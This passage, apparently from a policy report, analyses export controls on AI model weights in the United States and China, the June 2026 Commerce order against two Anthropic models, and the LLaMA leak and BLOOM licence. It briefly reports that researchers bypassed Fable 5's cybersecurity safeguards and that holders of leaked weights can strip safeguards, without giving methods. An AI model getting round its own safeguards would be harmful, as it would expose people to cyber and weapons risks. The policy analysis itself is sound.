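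The rule requires companies to keep ongoing records only of factory expansions. A company under review for a licensing deal must preserve whatever records it has, but that would not help if it had never logged who copied the weights. An AI version of the clause would have to require access logs from the start of the project and let the funder inspect them without waiting for a tip.

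## Model weights on export-control lists: the United States in 2025 and China in 2026

A CHIPS Act clawback can affect only companies that took the grant, but an export-control list applies to everyone subject to a country's law. The United States and China have both tried to add AI models to their lists. The American entry remained in the regulations for 22 months but was never enforced, and the Chinese entries are still in draft. Both governments treat published models much more leniently than private ones, so a public funder that decides whether a team may publish its weights also largely decides whether the list matters for those weights.

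### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, the first US export control on model weights. In the entry number, 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

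The entry covered the parameters of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 10,000 of these chips would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

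BIS chose to control weights because rivals cannot easily replace them. Model designs are often public or fairly easy to work out, but producing good weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone with the weights can also remove safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon. Companies would have needed a licence to send listed weights to any country, and BIS planned to refuse most applications except those for 18 allies. BIS reasoned that one leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

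BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had comparable ones, so it thought controlling them would be useless. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. BIS counted operations because, for a given model design, more computation generally produces a better model. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they would know early whether a model was likely to need a licence. BIS conceded that better measures of ability might appear and said it would consider them.

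### Open models and weaker closed models

The entry excluded models that were "published" as export law defines the term. It also excluded published models that had been trained further, if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher. Capability was judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks.

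The same figure could raise the threshold for closed models. If the best open model was as good as one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would leave the list. A company could also use up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train an open model further, keep the result private and export it without a licence.

BIS described this exemption as covering closed models weaker than the best open one, which nobody would have a reason to steal. However, the exemption was based on computing operations rather than ability, so a closed model that had used a lot of computing power to little effect could stay on the list even if an open model outperformed it. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do so, and the Department of Energy and the government's AI Safety Institute could issue technical opinions.

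The reference figure also did not depend on where the best open model came from. If a Chinese company published a strong enough model, American closed models of similar quality would drop off the American list. That is consistent with the Corson panel's view in 1982 that controls make little sense when a rival can get a substitute elsewhere, but it let foreign developers narrow the American control on their own.

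### The 2024 report on open weights

BIS left open models alone, following *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order on AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's adviser on telecoms policy, wrote the report. NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open weights, meaning how much more harm they make possible than closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but did not rule out future restrictions.

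NTIA recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models. Officials would collect evidence on what the most capable models can do, compare it with preset thresholds, and restrict access to weights or take other steps if warranted. This would place little burden on developers at first, but monitoring may detect a dangerous ability only after the model is public, when a restriction can affect only later releases.

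BIS also argued that small research groups use open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and that small companies have built products such as translation apps on them. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It therefore thought the benefits of free publication outweighed the risks "for now". By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers, most of whom publish their weights, had made significant progress in catching up with the American leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The gap between open and closed models, one of the reasons for the exemption, had therefore begun to narrow within two years.

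### Allies, employees and cloud providers

BIS created a licence exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies, which included Britain, Japan, Canada and Taiwan. These companies could receive listed weights without a licence in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China. They had to store the weights in a facility that met parts of BIS's security guidelines for approved data centres, even if the facility itself was not approved, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). BIS gave companies an extra eight months, until January 2026, to comply with these parts.

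The list of allies included only ten of the 27 EU member states. It left out the Czech Republic, home of the university that coordinates the EU's OpenEuroLLM project, and Switzerland, whose federal universities built Apertus. An American laboratory would have needed a licence to send either team a listed closed model, and BIS expected to refuse such licences.

Under the entry, BIS waived the deemed-export rules for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country, so a Chinese citizen at an American AI company could have worked with listed weights without a licence. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

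BIS also claimed authority over weights made abroad if a developer outside the United States trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to US export control. The rule could have covered a large closed model that a European university trained on a public supercomputer with Nvidia chips, even if no American money or staff were involved.

Cloud companies had duties because they often run the training for someone else. BIS added a warning sign on AI training to its published list of "red flags", which should prompt an exporter to ask more questions. If a cloud provider helped to train a listed model for a company headquartered outside the United States and the allied countries, it was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to take the weights abroad. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence where the rules required one or tell the customer to do so. A provider that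 ignored the warning risked liability for aiding and abetting an illegal export. Companies that received chips under the exception for allies also had to certify that they would not rent them to customers from other countries for training such models.

For Chinese customers, the red flag came close to a ban. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025), a lawyer's commentary, describes it as in effect a restriction on sales of certain cloud services to Chinese companies, which the earlier chip rules had not covered. BIS restricted these sales indirectly, by treating the finished weights as the export.

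BIS imposed no new restrictions on using even the most advanced models through apps or programming interfaces, so customers abroad could use a listed model within the limits its developer set. BIS presented this as a way to share the models' benefits while keeping the weights in secure places.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The Commerce Department said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. Several large American technology firms had criticised the rule, though some AI companies supported it. Most of the dispute was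 about the limits on chip sales, so the decision is weak evidence of whether the Trump administration opposed controlling weights in itself.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after news reports described it as rescinded. During that time, a company that exported listed weights without a licence was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule. An early version of a replacement, which also concerned chips, reached the White House for review in February 2026 and disappeared from the tracking system in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

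The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 with the rule on remote access to chips. BIS removed entry 4E091, the claim over foreign-made weights and the exception for allies, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. The new rule contains no replacement entry for weights. Its threshold for chips is lower in one respect. According to WilmerHale, the Diffusion Rule let companies send a foreign customer, as a low-volume order without a licence, more than twice the computing power that the new rule lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

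The US export-control list therefore has no entry specifically for AI models. An American developer still needs a licence to send closed weights to an embargoed country or an organisation on the Entity List, and BIS can restrict particular exports by writing to a company. Sending closed weights to an ordinary customer in Brazil or Poland generally needs no licence.

### Testing the 10^26 threshold

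The threshold is now too high to cover most of Anthropic's new models. On 4 December 2026 the company's chief science officer published details of how it trains them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than the threshold of 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

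Anthropic's claim covers most of its models, including some that it says pushed the frontier of capabilities. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If BIS had kept and enforced 4E091, the control might have covered those two models but missed several others that were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

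BIS had assumed that more computation means a better model if the design stays the same, but designs and training methods have changed. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130 and 140 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computation in pretraining than GPT-4.5.

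A fixed computation threshold covers fewer capable models as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model equal to one that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, well below the threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has similarly said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic cannot see its rivals' training data, but it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of them, which makes the recommendation more credible.

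A threshold of 10^25 training operations would be a poor choice for an export list, though it might suit a safety law that requires developers to publish information. Chinese developers have already trained models with about 2 × 10^25 operations and published many of their weights. By BIS's reasoning in 2025, a control on models that foreign competitors can match would achieve nothing. An export threshold therefore has to be low enough to include the best models and high enough to exclude those with foreign substitutes, and a count of operations may not separate the two groups.

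Outsiders also cannot easily check the count, because laboratories keep these figures secret for commercial reasons. McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated its training computation. BIS could have demanded a company's records during an investigation, but customers, partners and rivals would mostly have had to trust the developer's own classification.

### China's draft catalogue

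Since 2001, China has published a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or allows only with a licence, according to CGTN (2025). The government added some AI technology in 2020, including speech recognition and software that recommends content to individual users. It did so during President Trump's attempt to force a sale of TikTok, and a Chinese trade expert advised TikTok's owner to consider halting the talks, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). Under the 2020 rules, an exporter needed the government's provisional consent before negotiating a deal and a final permit before transferring anything.

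On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a detailed reading of the draft, counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements among the 40. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. For other large models, an exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

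- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The Chinese controls would cover more than the American entry did. Besides weights, they would include source code, design details, important intermediate versions of a model, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A Chinese company that kept its weights in China but taught a foreign partner its training methods could therefore need a licence.

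The three conditions affect different models. No Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October 2026, so that condition would have had no immediate effect. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each word, which reduces the computation needed. A parameter threshold covers these models better, but a developer could design a model to stay just below it.

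The top-ten condition is tied more directly to a model's ability, but it is vague because the ministries did not name a ranking. The measures include specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model, so a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. The Commerce Ministry justified the controls mainly by the risk that hostile groups would use AI to attack infrastructure or defence systems. That risk explains why a model that writes malicious code would need a licence, but not why one that ranks highly for safety would. Conditions like the safety ranking make more sense as protection for Chinese companies' intellectual property, which is how ChinaTalk classifies the controls on frontier models.

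### What counts as an export from China

While the ministries finish the catalogue, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user, or transfer it to a foreign owner or controller. ChinaTalk links the ownership rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Chinese government reversed the deal after a security review. Under the draft, officials could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence, even if the company had moved abroad.

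Running a listed model on servers outside China would also count as an export. If the Chinese developer owned the servers, it could qualify for an automatic licence. The rules for a foreign company's cloud are less clear. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, offers its models on Amazon's cloud service, and offering a listed model there would put a copy of the weights in an American company's data centre. That would be riskier for China than using a server the developer controls, so an automatic licence seems less likely unless the weights were already public.

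According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the Chinese draft does not cover access from abroad through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A company in Brazil, for example, could keep paying to use a listed model that runs in China. The Chinese ministries and BIS both proposed to control where the model file is, but not its use through a service.

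### The Chinese treatment of open source

China's proposed controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The Commerce Ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source AI development, joint research that uses resources abroad, and work on international standards. Under these licences, a company can go ahead with an export once it has registered it.

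The Chinese exemption protects openness less than the American one. Under 4E091 a developer could publish the weights of any model without telling BIS. China's exemption clearly covers weights that people can already download, but the first release of a listed model seems to depend on the automatic licence. The developer would have to register, and the ministries would learn of the release in advance and could stop granting licences automatically without rewriting the catalogue.

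Posting weights on a public website may not require registration, since nobody signs a contract. But the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Developers have to judge for themselves whether to report a release.

The ministries allowed a month for comments on the proposal and do not appear to have adopted the revised catalogue by early December 2026. The registration duty, however, is already in force and covers exports that companies had begun but not completed by 16 October. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. It also says companies have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue takes effect, because weights that are already public would escape the controls.

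### A publicly funded model under each list

Neither government made an exception for publicly funded models. Suppose a university uses a government grant to train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model is better than any open one. The operations alone would put it on either list. What the team could do next would depend on the country:

| What the team does | United States, if BIS had enforced 4E091 | China, under the October 2026 draft |
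|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for anyone to use and share | No licence | Probably registration and an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to users who promise not to share them | Licence for users abroad, unless the exception for allies applies | Probably a licence |
| Sends the weights privately to a university in France | No licence if the French university stores them securely | Licence, possibly automatic for joint research |
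| Sends them privately to a university in Prague | Licence, which BIS would probably refuse | Licence, possibly automatic for joint research |
| Runs the model on its own servers in Brazil | No licence if the servers are secure | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Lets people abroad use it through a website | No licence | Not an export |

In the United States, the difference between the first two rows would have mattered most to funders. Export law treats information as published only if people may freely pass it on. A release like that of GPT-NL, the Dutch model whose users sign terms, would probably not have qualified. A grant agency that limited sharing to approved researchers as a precaution could have put the model on the control list, while one that required full publication would have kept it off. The exemption fitted the principle of NSDD-189 that unclassified fundamental research should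 stay open, but it made no allowance for partial sharing.

American funders' own terms matter more now that 4E091 is gone. Export law would generally allow a start-up to sell private weights to a French company, so the main restriction on such a sale is now the two-year limit in the Genesis Mission's Proprietary appendix.

China's draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and public bodies are the most likely source of such data. The ministry's automatic licences would not help, because China does not license exports of prohibited technologies. If a state laboratory trained a model on sensitive geological or defence records, it probably could not lawfully publish the weights, however small the model's advantage over those already available. To publish the weights, a laboratory would have to keep such records out of the training data from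 the start, much as the Department of Energy plans to do with Genesis-Science-1.

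## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

BIS never enforced its control on model weights, but in June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, wrote to Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had built both with private money, so no grant terms applied. The order is still the clearest test of restricting a model by its users' nationality, which a public funder might also want to do. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

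### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a framework with AI developers within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would choose some of those partners with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

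The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that under this design, developers could decline to take part, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### Release and shutdown

Anthropic had held back Mythos because of its hacking abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

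On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public comment. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered customers abroad and foreign employees in Anthropic's own offices.

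Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). An online service can use an internet address or a payment card to estimate a customer's location, but neither reveals citizenship. Anthropic disabled both models for all users that evening and left its other models running.

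### Reasons and replies

Lutnick wrote, without giving the evidence, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The public argument was about Fable's safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to bypass. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

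Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a fair and transparent process. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter.

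Outsiders cannot settle the factual dispute, because the government has not published its evidence. Its motives are also hard to judge. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order.

Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to deal with a faulty safeguard. An American criminal could use the same bypass, and a foreign intelligence service could use an American's account. The Commerce Department probably restricted foreigners because export law lets it restrict exports, not because only foreigners posed a risk.

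### Partial exemption and lifting

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable, according to a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026).

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commitments he listed in return. Anthropic would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to the Atlantic Council, access to Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic restored worldwide access to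 Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

None of the commitments on Lutnick's list involves checking citizenship. The government started with an export control, which binds a company without its consent, and ended with promises that work more like the terms of a grant. The threat of another letter gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep those promises.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on one provision of the Export Control Reform Act and one of the export regulations:

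- Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

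Mayer Brown accepted that Mythos's reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in every country on that basis. Section 744.22 supports barring Anthropic from serving a Russian spy agency, but not requiring it to get permission to serve a schoolteacher in Norway. The government could correctly answer that spies open accounts in friendly countries, but the same reasoning would justify worldwide restrictions on almost any export.

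Another problem, according to the commentary on Mondaq, is that export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was needed.

### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separated three things that the order might control.

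The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who can open the files, and could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Just Security has argued that regulators neglect this risk, since an adversary can get useful information from a public model without having the weights. This theory supports a control on certain answers, but it supports a ban on the whole model only if the developer's filters cannot block those answers. Whether the filters could do so was the point in dispute.

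Anthropic's account suggests that the order restricts access to the models. Of the possible readings, this one has the weakest legal support. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would change this.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the deemed-export rule to a foreign user inside the United States. The rule covers a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so theoretical or potential access is not enough. A user who types questions into Fable sees no weights, design or code.

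The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs and so acquires some of its abilities. The essay responds with a comparison to a program's object code, which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes even though an expert can partly reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is persuasive for users inside the United States but less so for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. Anthropic, however, was not sending users abroad any part of the model.

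The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exclusion for published information. This defence seems weaker, since the company had not published either model's weights.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

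### A university or laboratory under the same order

Suppose a university laboratory has 30 members who use a restricted model to write code. Fourteen are US citizens, four are permanent residents, and 12 are visa holders from China, India, Germany and Canada. All 12 would lose access under Lutnick's order. The usual deemed-export rules base the licence requirement on a person's home country, so the Germans and Canadians might not need a licence, but the order made no such distinction. It also covered exports to any destination, so it would have restricted an American professor using the model at a conference in Paris.

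The university could identify its foreign members more easily than Anthropic, because it keeps immigration records for its students and staff. Enforcing the distinction would be harder, because research groups often share one account or call a model from their own programs. The laboratory would need a separate login for each person and a check on every program. Members could still pass answers to each other, which would not matter if the order controlled only access but could be a violation if it also controlled the answers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers as well as developers to consider controls based on their users' nationality.

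As a customer, the university would probably not need to apply for a licence, because Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic. It would depend on Anthropic to get the licence, and Anthropic would want proof that the university's checks worked. The fundamental research exclusion would not help, because it protects the results of the university's own research, not products it buys.

A national laboratory would be better placed than Anthropic to comply with such an order, because the Department of Energy's laboratories already vet foreign nationals under a separate order and Oak Ridge logs remote access. But given 90 minutes on a Friday evening, a laboratory might well switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

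An order aimed at a university's own unpublished model would be more disruptive. Foreign members of the team could not open the weights without a licence, and a doctoral student might lose access to the model their thesis is about. Entry 4E091, the Biden administration's unenforced control on weights, had a waiver for company staff that would have avoided this for firms like Anthropic. If the university had already posted the weights for anyone to download, the order would probably have no effect, because the published-information exclusion would apply.

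Eligibility rules based on a person's employer are much easier to apply than rules based on nationality. ACCESS and Horizon Europe can check an institution once and then admit its foreign staff. A nationality rule treats colleagues in the same office differently, and at an American university it would exclude many of the people doing the research.

### Approval without a published rule

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested the limit, and the administration reportedly cleared a general release in early July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

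Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objected that Congress had not authorised such a system and that a president could use it to favour allies. He wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

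Two episodes are limited evidence of a lasting system, and the government withdrew or relaxed both restrictions within three weeks. Still, developers now have good reason to ask officials before a release. Customers abroad have less say, and *License To Model* (2026), a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, warns that international companies may lose American AI tools they depend on.

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before release, so a ban on sharing could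 end a useful outside check.

Two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold (2026), *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for records about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. They withheld all 30 records they had found, including a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny (2026), *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

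De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers pre-release review reasonable but the secrecy unnecessary. Officials have long published technical thresholds in export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. A similar threshold for models would at least let a university know whether its project was covered. The executive order put no new duties on universities, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

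On 29 September, six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising safety policies, risk reviews and outside audits. President Trump described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The accord is voluntary and did not remove the department's power to send another letter.

### The November rule

BIS's November rule on remote access to chips does not restrict access to models, so it leaves the legal question from June open. But it weakens the argument that BIS has always treated remote computing as outside its powers, though the rule's legal basis is uncertain.

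The rule also selects customers by where a company or its ultimate parent is based, not by citizenship. According to National Law Review, BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to give information as a warning sign. Ownership can be hard to trace, but a data centre has far fewer customers to check than a chatbot provider, and it doesn't need to know the citizenship of each person who logs in.

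Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish its technical criteria for models in 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models worried the government. BIS does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

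## Weights released under conditions: LLaMA and BLOOM

Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos in an evening because its customers never had the weights. Two earlier developers released their models' weights and relied on licences to control what recipients did with them. Meta limited who could receive LLaMA, a language model it had funded itself, but lost control of the weights within a week. BigScience, an international research project, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and let anyone download it, but prohibited certain uses.

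### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. CyberScoop reported that researchers had to apply and that Meta decided case by case. Each successful applicant received a complete copy of the weights and promised not to pass it on.

LLaMA's four sizes together take up only about 235 gigabytes. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a torrent link for downloading them on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a torrent also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. One person asked Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

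Developers built on the model almost immediately. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Three days later a Stanford team announced Alpaca, which it had made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The team took its public demonstration offline about a week later because it was expensive to run and gave false answers. On 30 March researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and two other universities released Vicuna, a larger chatbot that cost about $300 to train.

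The university teams tried to respect Meta's licence. The Vicuna team published only the difference between each of its weights and the corresponding LLaMA weight. Someone with a copy of LLaMA could add the two together to get Vicuna, but the differences were useless alone. Stanford later released Alpaca in the same way. This would have limited both models to researchers Meta had approved, but LLaMA was already available to everyone by torrent.

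### Meta's response and the senators' questions

Meta did not change its release plan. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the company still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also sent copyright takedown notices, including one to GitHub in March over a script that downloaded the weights. Such notices work against an American company that hosts files, but not against a torrent shared by thousands of strangers.

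On 6 June the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given the model's "seemingly minimal" protections. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had tracked the copies or sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an online service or a restricted workspace instead.

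These are good questions for any funder that plans to share weights with a limited group, but Meta does not appear to have published answers. Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat, though Meta repeated its commitment to open science. The following month, Meta largely stopped choosing recipients and let almost anyone who accepted a licence and a list of banned uses download Llama 2, including for commercial use. Meta said at the time that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model.

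The risk of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 18 per cent for 20 recipients and 87 per cent for 200. Vetting can lower each recipient's chance of leaking it, but a funder that approves thousands of people should expect a leak.

### BLOOM's public grant and licence

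BigScience trained BLOOM between March and July 2022 on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that the French government funds. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper, hundreds of researchers took part. The model has 176 billion weights and can write in 46 human languages. BigScience estimated that the computing grant was worth €3 million, while *Nature* reported $7 million of publicly funded computing time. Either sum is small compared with what companies now spend on a leading model, but far more than most university teams could raise.

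The restrictions seem to have come from BigScience's own members rather than from the French agencies that provided the computer. Anyone could download the weights under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lists 13 prohibited uses. Users may not, for example, generate false information to harm others, present machine-written text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, give medical advice, or predict whether someone will commit a crime. The list does not mention military use and the licence does not distinguish between countries, so it would not have helped a government keep the model from a foreign army.

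The restrictions pass from one user to the next by contract, like a flow-down clause in a grant but with no planned end. Anyone who shares BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must include the same restrictions in the new licence and tell the recipients about them. Derived models include fine-tuned versions and also new models trained on BLOOM's outputs (distillation), which may contain none of BLOOM's original weights.

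Some developers did pass the terms on. In 2023 the American companies SambaNova and Together released BLOOMChat, a chatbot based on BLOOM, under the permissive Apache licence, modified to include BLOOM's bans. If someone shared the file without the terms, BigScience would have to rely on copyright to enforce them against anyone who received it that way, and copyright may not cover the weights.

### Whether anyone enforced the terms

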